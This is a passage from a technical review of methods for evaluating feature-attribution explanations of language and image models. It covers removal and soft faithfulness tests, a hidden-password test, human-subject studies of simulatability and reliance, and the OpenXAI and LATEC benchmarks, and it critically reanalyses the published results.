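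Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how the probability of the output fell. CAGE beat the direct method in all 80 comparisons in their two main tables, by an average of 11% in one table and 16% in the other. Both methods started from the same direct scores, so the gain must come from the graph.

Their other test is much weaker. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. A real sentence counted as covered if its share of the total score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the real sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with a best result of 0.635. But giving every sentence the same score would achieve perfect coverage whenever there are no more filler sentences than real ones, as in the example they print. With four of each, every sentence gets 1/8 of the total, which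 is half of the 1/4 equal split and just enough to count as covered. CAGE may therefore have gained partly by spreading scores more evenly.

### Comparing methods at equal retained information

Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan adapted a gentler form of the removal test to text generation. It treats each attribution score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To test sufficiency, it keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps the token with probability $1 - s_i$. The Hellinger distance then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from $p$ to $p'$:

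$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \Big[ \sum_{w} \big(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p'_w}\big)^2 \Big]^{1/2}$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance in the first test and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance in the second. The two scores, both better when higher, are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

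Huang and Chan noticed that a method that generally gives words high scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and so disturbs the output less. On film reviews, one method kept 8 words on average, while random scores kept 80. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than the 0.089 of the best of the six established methods in the comparison.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average over its $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

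$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, suppose one method scores four words 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, and another scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 0.84 words on average and the second keeps 1.4. With $\pi = 0.35$, $\alpha$ is 1/2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

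On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they compared seven existing methods, random scores and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models, as they should. But on the corrected Soft-NC, random scores did at least as well as three of the seven existing methods on each model. Either those methods are bad at finding words whose removal matters, or the test still doesn't measure how well they do it.

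Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one and by 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, plain attention and a method called Value Zeroing would both be ahead. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model on these same scores, but ran most of the other methods with default settings. On ordinary deletion and insertion tests, a different method came first in each of the four combinations of test and model, and Grad-ELLM never did. The correction is still sound, and anyone using soft tests should adopt it.

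### A password hidden in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long essay and asked the model for the password. If the model answered correctly, they computed attributions for the answer. Their Hit Ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, in per cent:

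| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO, their own method | 45.3 | 15.4 |

They conclude that existing methods collapse on long prompts, with over 90% of the score going to irrelevant text. But the share of tokens that were relevant was also ten times smaller in the long prompts. By these figures, AT2 gave an average relevant token about 3 times the score of an average irrelevant one in the short prompts and about 8 times in the long ones, so by that measure it separated them better as the text grew. In the long prompts, a method that gave every relevant token 8 times the score of every irrelevant token would rank them perfectly and still have a Hit Ratio of only about 5.5%. ABO itself puts 85% of its score on irrelevant text in those prompts.

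The evidence against the gradient norm is stronger, since relevant tokens scored only about 1.5 times as high as irrelevant ones at either length. A heat map of AT2's scores also shows considerable weight on punctuation and function words in the essay, so a developer reading such a map could easily pick out the wrong words.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the design of the prompts that the essay does not influence the answer. But a long essay may make the password harder to retrieve and so change the probability of "Yin". If it does, a faithful method should give the essay some weight.

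In another experiment, they tested the rankings directly by removing the lowest-scored tokens from question-answering prompts and measuring accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6% of questions correctly when tokens were ranked by gradient norm and 81.7% when they were ranked by ABO. With 95% removed, accuracy was 10.1% and 51.2%, respectively. Even the gradient norm was therefore good enough for discarding half a prompt, but it was far too crude to identify the few tokens that mattered most.

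ABO adds a number $\alpha_i$ to the attention that the model pays to token $i$ and searches for the values that minimise

$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards values that make the output $y$ more likely. The second term, where $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1, keeps most values small, which also helps with the Hit Ratio. The scores show which tokens would make the output more likely if the model attended to them more, and these may not be the tokens it used. For example, when a prompt contained three contradictory passwords, the model answered with the first. Increasing its attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer.

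### Whether the published gains can be compared

The new methods all come with favourable results:

| Method | Models | Data | Rivals | Test | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA, Pramanik and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 3B | LongRA, TellMeWhy, WikiBio, own passages | Nine, including Integrated Gradients | Uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS, score on the right passage | Best throughout |
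| Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues | Six from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families | LAMBADA, IWSLT2017 | Established gradient methods | Token removal | Fisher and Temperature Scopes better in 10 of 12 settings |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | IMDB, SST2, BoolQ, TellMeWhy, WikiBio | Seven, including Integrated Gradients | Corrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS | Best average Soft-NC |
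| CAGE, Walker and Ewetz | Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B | Facts, maths problems, MorehopQA | The same five methods without the graph | Sentence removal, coverage | Better in every removal test |
| ABO, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, a 14B DeepSeek model | Hidden passwords | Six, including AT2 | Hit Ratio | Best throughout |

The HETA and Grad-ELLM scores are on different scales, although they look the most comparable because both papers use TellMeWhy (questions about stories), WikiBio (biographies), a version of Llama 3.1 70B and tests with the same names. Soft-NS must be between 0 and 1 under the formula above, but Pramanik and colleagues report values from −0.22 to 2.60. They also used the uncorrected tests, so some of HETA's lead could reflect how much text it kept.

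In their passage test, the HETA researchers joined a story to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracted the story's share of the score from the science passage's share. Since HETA's scores are never negative and the shares add up to 1, the result can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10. The printed definition must differ from what the researchers computed, and until they explain the difference, no one else can reproduce these figures or compare other results with them.

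Of the methods in the table's papers, only ABO and AT2 have been compared directly. ABO beat AT2 on the password test and on answering questions from heavily shortened prompts, but ABO's inventors ran both experiments, and neither experiment measured what AT2 learns to predict. Walker and Ewetz explicitly exclude methods that, like AT2, fit a simple model to ablations. Each of the other papers shows, at most, that a method beat certain rivals on certain data by one test, so someone choosing between HETA, CAGE and Fisher Scope has no common result to go by.

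### Finding words that provoke toxic output

Zhang and colleagues also tried a safety application. They took 1,225 prompts known to make language models produce toxic text, computed which prompt tokens made words on a list of toxic terms more likely, and replaced those tokens with spaces. Mistral 7B then continued the edited prompts, and an automatic classifier rated the continuations.

| Tokens replaced according to | Average toxicity |
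|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.53 |
| TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 0.41 |
| TDD, which reads the model's intermediate predictions | 0.36 |
| AT2 | 0.28 |
| ABO | 0.24 |

This checks the attributions by intervention, which a heat map alone would not do. The differences between methods suggest that some found more effective triggers than others. But the table has no row for replacing random tokens or blanking the openly offensive ones, so it's unclear how much of the fall could have been achieved without an attribution method. An average over many prompts also doesn't confirm that any particular token was a trigger.

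In a further experiment, the researchers took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading them, and increased its attention to the overlooked words. The model then solved 45 of them. But people had picked the words by hand, so the result doesn't show whether ABO's scores would have found them. It is also hard to tell how much the choice of words mattered, because there was no comparison in which other words got the extra attention or the model just tried again.

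### From a high score to a tested claim

Token scores are useful for suggesting hypotheses when a few tokens in the prompt carry most of the influence and someone can rerun the model to check. Low scores are much less reliable for ruling a phrase out, because repetition, positive and negative scores that cancel, and missing words can all hide an influence. An auditor who needs to show that a prompt's mention of a person's religion had no effect should therefore change the mention and compare the outputs, whatever its score.

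When Llama 3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal", Semantic Scope highlighted the word "Columbia", and when the model predicted "conservative", it highlighted "the South". Liu and colleagues read this as a sign of possible political bias. A developer could test the hypothesis that "Columbia" makes "liberal" more likely.

1. Replace the whole phrase with several natural alternatives, such as other universities, and change every repeated mention at the same time. This avoids the gaps that deletion leaves.
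2. Make similar replacements in phrases with low scores, to see how much the output changes after any edit.
3. Measure the same target that the attribution explained. For a whole response, generate several answers to each version, since the model's wording varies from run to run.
4. Repeat the test on new prompts that played no part in choosing the phrase.

If $A$ is the suspected phrase, $B$ a comparison phrase, and $x_{A \to r}$ the prompt with $A$ replaced by $r$, the quantity to report is

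$$\operatorname{mean}_r \big[f(x) - f(x_{A \to r})\big] - \operatorname{mean}_{B, r} \big[f(x) - f(x_{B \to r})\big]$$

The individual replacements are also informative. If "liberal" stays just as likely when Columbia is replaced by other universities in New York but becomes less likely with universities in Texas, the model is probably responding to the region rather than to Columbia itself.

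## Experiments with people

Most of the tests described so far don't require anyone to read an explanation. Experiments with people have three main designs. The first compares the words an explanation highlights with the words annotators marked, the second tests whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, and the third tests whether it helps them do a task. A method can do well in one and badly in the others.

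### Agreement with words that people marked

Comparing explanations with annotators' judgments is the cheapest experiment because the annotators are needed only once. They mark the words that justify each label, and researchers can then score any number of explanations against these human rationales. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets with such rationales, including film reviews, fact-checking claims and multiple-choice questions.

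Let $H$ be the set of tokens that the annotators marked and $E$ the set that the explanation selects. Token-level F1 combines precision $P$, the share of selected tokens that annotators also marked, with recall $R$, the share of marked tokens that the explanation found:

$$P = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the annotators marked "dull" and "lifeless" and the explanation selects "dull", "camera" and "the", precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues vary the cut-off and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), so they don't have to decide how many tokens to select.

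People don't fully agree on these markings either. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement in six datasets, where annotators' average F1 against a reference marking ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. Some markings also include only enough evidence to justify the label, so an explanation can lose points for relevant words that the annotators didn't need to mark.

The bigger problem is that annotators mark the words a model ought to use, which may not be the words it does use. If the classifier relies on the director's name, a faithful explanation gets an F1 of 0, while an unfaithful one that highlights "dull" and "lifeless" gets a perfect 1. A ranking based on F1 would therefore mislead a developer looking for shortcuts, because it penalises the explanations that reveal them. Highlighting the planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' experiments would count as an error, since no annotator would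 have marked them as a reason to like a film.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish this agreement from faithfulness, and their results show how much the two can differ. The table gives AUPRC and comprehensiveness for two of the datasets, with comprehensiveness averaged over several amounts of removed text. Higher is better for both.

| | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
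| Film reviews, AUPRC | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Common-sense questions, AUPRC | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Common-sense questions, comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |

On both datasets, the two measures rank attention, the gradient and LIME in opposite orders. On the common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, yet removing its top words lowered the output most. Removal tests favour methods based on deletion, so this doesn't prove that LIME was right. On two of the other datasets, however, LIME came first on both measures.

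Researchers still use these overlap scores. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews. SHAP's attributions best matched human rationales, while DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, scored best overall on faithfulness. Overlap can show whether a model uses the evidence people want it to use, but only if the attribution is already known to be faithful. Otherwise, a low score could come from either the model or the method.

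### Predicting the model's output

If an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what the model will do. Simulatability is how well people can make these predictions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version.

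In the simplest forward test, people see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. However, the explanation may reveal that output. LIME's display can include the predicted probability, and anyone who knows the baseline output can add Integrated Gradients' scores to it to recover the model's output. A worthless method could highlight the first word whenever the model outputs "positive" and the last word whenever it outputs "negative". People would soon predict the outputs perfectly without learning anything about why the model produced them.

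Explanations can also help people predict a model's outputs when the method uses no information about the model's internals. *ALMANACS* (2023) points out that this can happen if the model is usually right. An explanation would then only need to argue for the correct answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to block both routes. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews, and the other used tabular census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

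- LIME showed the five most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction would probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary listed edits that would change the prediction.
- Prototype, which is itself a model, showed the most similar known case.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The new inputs came without explanations, which could have revealed the model's output. In the counterfactual test, participants saw explanations of the original inputs and predicted the model's output for edited versions. The model had misclassified half the forward-test inputs, and half the edits changed its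 prediction, so guessing the true label or assuming no change would not help.

Without explanations, participants averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The changes below are in percentage points, pooled across the two tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
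| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, only Prototype's gain of 9.5 points on counterfactuals was significant. They call the LIME result definitive, which is too strong. The two analyses contain 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The confidence intervals are also too wide to rank LIME reliably above Anchor or to conclude that it is useless on text.

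Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not detectably predict whether participants got the next answer right. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Composite explanations were among the most highly rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learned from an explanation.

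Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but their participants always did the round with explanations second and had more practice by then. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed results from 723, about 30 for each condition on each of three image tasks:

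1. A network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, and participants could use the explanations to discover this fault.
2. Another network distinguished leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart.
3. The last distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the pictures were ones that it had misclassified.

Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones without explanations, and repeated this twice with other pictures. One group saw no explanations. Another saw a control map that marks visually striking regions without using the network, in case any heat map made people pay more attention. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group that saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

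| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%, and Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, and for foxes no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not which properties of those parts it responds to. This matters little when the map highlights a patch of snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, a viewer can't tell which property of the ear matters.

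They also compared these scores with a deletion test of faithfulness and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. They take this as a warning against optimising methods for faithfulness. But they compared only six methods on three tasks, and a deletion score is an uncertain measure of faithfulness. The methods also differ in how blurred or cluttered their maps look, which could affect people however faithful the maps are.

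Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by directly controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed curves of 200 points to 200 people with university degrees and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, though there was no AI. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the map sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. The heat maps stayed visible in the final test, but they couldn't reveal the class because their location didn't depend on it.

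After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it. Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct maps, 62% with maps that were 85% correct, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was too uncertain to interpret, but the other two did clearly worse than the group with fully correct maps. This is good evidence that errors in a heat map can reduce understanding even when the map looks the same.

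Baer and colleagues interpret the lack of a further drop below 70% as a threshold. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to guessing and had almost no room to fall. Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, and only 14 could name the rule. In the least correct condition, 2 of 48 could name it, yet 37% said they understood how the AI worked.

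Some researchers now replace the people in such tests with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can do well without using the explanation, in which case its success is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Helping people with a task

Predicting a model is rarely anyone's real job. A doctor wants the right diagnosis and a developer wants to find the fault, as in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore define the value of an explanation as the improvement it causes in a specified decision. With accuracy as the measure, this is

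$$\text{value} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

They applied the definition to a controlled experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged, with help from a model, whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. One kind of explanation was a LIME heat map of the review, and another was the two most similar reviews from the data. As a control, some participants saw heat maps that highlighted random words.

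| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heat map | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Most of the gain in the first row seems to come from seeing highlighted words at all. The intervals for LIME and random highlighting overlap, so it is unclear whether LIME's choice of words contributed anything. Without the random control, the first row would look like a success for LIME.

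Highlighting may raise people's accuracy by making them more willing to follow the model. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and a person accepts 60% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. She accepts 48 right predictions and rejects 8 wrong ones, so she judges 56 reviews correctly. If highlighting leads her to accept 75% of each, she accepts 60 right predictions and rejects 5 wrong ones, for a total of 65. Her accuracy rises by nine points although she has become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the model were right on only 40 of the 100 reviews, the same change would lower her score from 48 to 45.

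Measuring accuracy alone would miss this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such experiments, lists separate measures of over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right). In the example, over-reliance rises from 12 reviews to 15 while overall accuracy improves. A study of whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model needs both measures.

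Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation, one of them written by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. They attribute the difference between the two experiments to how well people did without explanations. For deceptive reviews, they estimate that people without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that the texts made possible. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations added little to what people had already worked out. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, to see whether there is room for improvement.

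### Misreading highlighted words

These experiments assume that people read a heat map as its designers intended. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this with 100 crowd workers. The workers saw 150 Wikipedia sentences with words coloured by their supposed importance to a fact-checking model, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The colours showed random scores for 64 workers and SHAP values for the other 36.

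The colours of neighbouring words affected people's ratings of a word's importance. With random scores, the rating of a moderately coloured word shifted towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". If the two were unrelated, the rating shifted the other way, so a strongly coloured neighbour made the word seem less important. Longer words and capital letters also affected the ratings.

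A faithful map can therefore still mislead. Suppose it correctly gives "New" a high score and "York" a moderate one, because the model responds mainly to "New". A reader may overrate "York" and conclude that the model responds to the city, and more accurate scores wouldn't prevent this.

The word's own colour still had by far the strongest influence, and some of the neighbour effects only just reached significance. With SHAP values, the neighbour effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. Jacovi and colleagues present the study only as proof that such distortions occur in one plausible setting, and they question whether explanations should score single words at all. Phrase scores might be easier to read, but adding up token scores doesn't reliably produce them.

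### Whether usefulness is enough

Guo and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding, and that explanations should be judged by the decisions they improve. Much of this is convincing, since Baer and colleagues' participants often learned nothing from perfectly correct maps, and an explanation that nobody can use has little value to a doctor. Researchers who name the decision must also say what the explanation is for, which they often don't have to do when they report a faithfulness score.

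But people can benefit from a false explanation, as they did from the random heat maps and would from Jacovi and Goldberg's fake explainer. The benefit may also disappear when conditions change, as in the example where the model became less accurate. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which even incorrect explanations raised trust. They also describe an experiment by Spitzer and others in which incorrect explanations left people worse at a task on architectural styles, even after they stopped using the AI.

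Whether an explanation only needs to be useful depends on what it is for. If a hotel website only wants its staff to catch more deceptive reviews, a random heat map that reliably helps them is worth having, as long as nobody presents it as the model's reasons. But a rejected loan applicant or an auditor needs a true statement about the model, so a persuasive but false explanation fails them even if they are satisfied with it.

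Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two, so any benefit must come from helping people use information they already have. The proof assumes that the reasoner knows how inputs, predictions, explanations and true answers are related. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model doesn't know this, so a faithful explanation can give her new information about the model.

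None of these experiments can establish which method is best in general. In Colin and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM came first for huskies and last for foxes, even though the participants came from the same online marketplace and followed the same procedure. The choice of participants could matter as much. A botanist may learn nothing from a heat map that directs a lay person to the veins of a leaf, and Hase and Bansal chose students with some quantitative training because understanding the explanations required it. Someone choosing a method for radiologists would learn more from a small trial with radiologists than from any of these rankings, as long as the trial included one group without explanations and another with random ones.

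## Benchmarks, toolkits and tests of the metrics themselves

A developer with no time to run her own experiment may look for a published ranking of methods. Two rankings are comparable only if they use the same data, trained models, method settings, baseline and metric, and the same rule for combining scores if there are several metrics. Each of these choices can change the result. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, for example, changing the baseline more than doubled Integrated Gradients' precision on one planted token. A shared benchmark would set all these choices in advance.

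### How many metrics there are

Researchers are far from agreeing even on a metric. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 articles in search of metrics that score explanations without human participants. They found 362 articles that proposed a new metric or a variant of one. They sorted the more than 400 metrics in these articles into 41 groups by how the metrics work. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness, and three more do so in part. Metrics in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with an answer that is supposed to be known. Those in the next largest, with 75, alter the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest. Half the groups have five publications or fewer, and eight have only one.

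The count of 41 groups is a rough measure of fragmentation. Some groups measure speed or length, which nobody would expect to agree with faithfulness, so including them makes the count too high. But the largest group combines planted features with words that annotators marked, and only planted features test faithfulness, so treating them as one group makes the count too low. The review also left out articles that only reused an existing metric, so it doesn't show which metrics are popular. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, and that researchers have no agreed way to combine the metrics.

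### What the toolkits fix

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) fixes more of the choices in an evaluation than most benchmarks do. It offers eight tabular datasets, seven of them real, on subjects such as credit, crime and heart disease, and supplies a trained logistic regression and a small neural network for each. It also publishes default settings for the explanation methods and the metrics, and leaderboards on which anyone can enter a new method. The leaderboards have no overall score, so users sort the methods by whichever metric they prefer.

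The first version of OpenXAI listed seven methods and 22 metrics, and a later one lists six methods and eleven metrics. The difference seems to come from what each version counts. The seventh method is a control that assigns random scores. Of the eleven metrics, eight measure faithfulness and three measure stability. OpenXAI can also compute each metric separately for two groups of people, such as men and women, and treats a large gap as a sign of unfairness. Counting these eleven comparisons as metrics brings the total to 22.

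Fixed settings make results repeatable, but users still need to check the settings. OpenXAI's settings for Integrated Gradients turn off the multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. The method listed in its tables as Integrated Gradients therefore computes the average slope along the line from the baseline to the input, and these averages don't add up to the change in output. A developer who uses the standard version can't rely on the method's ranking in those tables.

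Quantus is a library of 27 metrics, by Dembinsky and colleagues' count, for properties such as faithfulness, stability and agreement with an object's location. Agarwal and colleagues, whose own toolkit competes with Quantus, say it does not aim to rank methods or publish leaderboards. Its users therefore choose the data and models themselves, and can also change a metric's settings. EvalxNLP, the toolkit used to compare eight methods on film reviews, is for text, which OpenXAI's data and leaderboards do not cover.

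### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

The LATEC benchmark, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is much larger. It covers two-dimensional images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe a shape by points on its surface. It uses three datasets and three networks for each kind of data. Some of the 17 methods work only with certain networks, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. Scoring each with 20 metrics gives the paper's total of 7,560 combinations.

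Eleven metrics measure faithfulness and six measure robustness, which here means stability under small changes to the input. The other three measure complexity and favour explanations that concentrate their scores on few features. This table gives some of the faithfulness ranks on flat images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Faithfulness Correlation measures how well the scores match the changes in output when features are altered, and Pixel Flipping is a deletion test.

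| Method | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping | ROAD | Infidelity | Average over all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 |
| LRP Attention | 16 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backprop | 1 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 10.7 |
| LIME | 14 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

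A researcher who used only Faithfulness Correlation would recommend Guided Backprop, while one who used only ROAD would rank it last. Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, have similar average ranks, but the metrics disagree more about LRP Attention. They mostly place Integrated Gradients near the middle, whereas three rank LRP Attention first and three others rank it 16th or 17th. The standard deviation of LRP Attention's ranks is 6.0, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random.

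Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. For the 14 methods that don't depend on attention, the faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of the combinations of image dataset and network. They did so in every combination for Expected Gradients and in none for occlusion. The test compares only eleven ranks and can easily miss moderate agreement, so the other 56% don't prove that the metrics ranked methods at random. The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or the network.

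### Combining the ranks

Klein and colleagues do not average raw scores, which would be meaningless because some metrics are correlations between −1 and 1 and others have no upper limit.

1. For each method and metric, take the median score on each combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians over the combinations.
3. Rank the methods on each metric separately.
4. Report the mean and median of each method's ranks, along with their standard deviation, so that readers can see how far the metrics disagree.

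The last step is a clear improvement on reporting a single average. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so 17 methods with almost identical scores still get ranks from 1 to 17. The mean also weights every metric equally, so a group of similar metrics has more influence on the result than a single distinct one.

On volumes, three of the faithfulness metrics put all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which closely follows the order in which the paper lists them, possibly because many scores were tied and the software kept the methods in their original order. Without these three metrics, DeepLIFT rises from fifth place to first, and LRP Attention falls from second to ninth. Anyone can redo this calculation because the researchers published the ranks on every metric and the underlying 378,000 scores.

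### Why Expected Gradients came first

Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, avoids the choice of a single baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many examples from a dataset $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x_i') \, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

On 2D images, Expected Gradients ranked second to DeepLIFT SHAP on faithfulness and first on robustness. On 3D volumes, it ranked fourth on faithfulness and second on robustness. It had the best total on both kinds of data when its average ranks for the two properties were added together. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first method to try, particularly when the choice of baseline is unclear. None of the 18 earlier comparisons they examined had included it.

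Their claim that it ranks "consistently" among the top methods for both properties is too strong. On point clouds, it ranked only about eighth of 14 for each property, and on 2D images it came last of 17 on every complexity metric.

Expected Gradients' robustness ranking may depend partly on how some of the metrics are calculated. Agarwal and others introduced three of the six robustness metrics, which divide the change in each score by the score itself. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 then counts as 100%, while a change from 0.500 to 0.501 counts as 0.2%. This penalises methods that give many features scores close to zero. On flat images, the four methods with the best complexity ranks came between 11th and 15th on all three of these metrics, while Expected Gradients, which spreads its scores most widely, came first. On the other three robustness metrics, it came sixth, seventh and ninth. If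 the three related metrics are counted as one, it still has the best average on flat images, though by a smaller margin.

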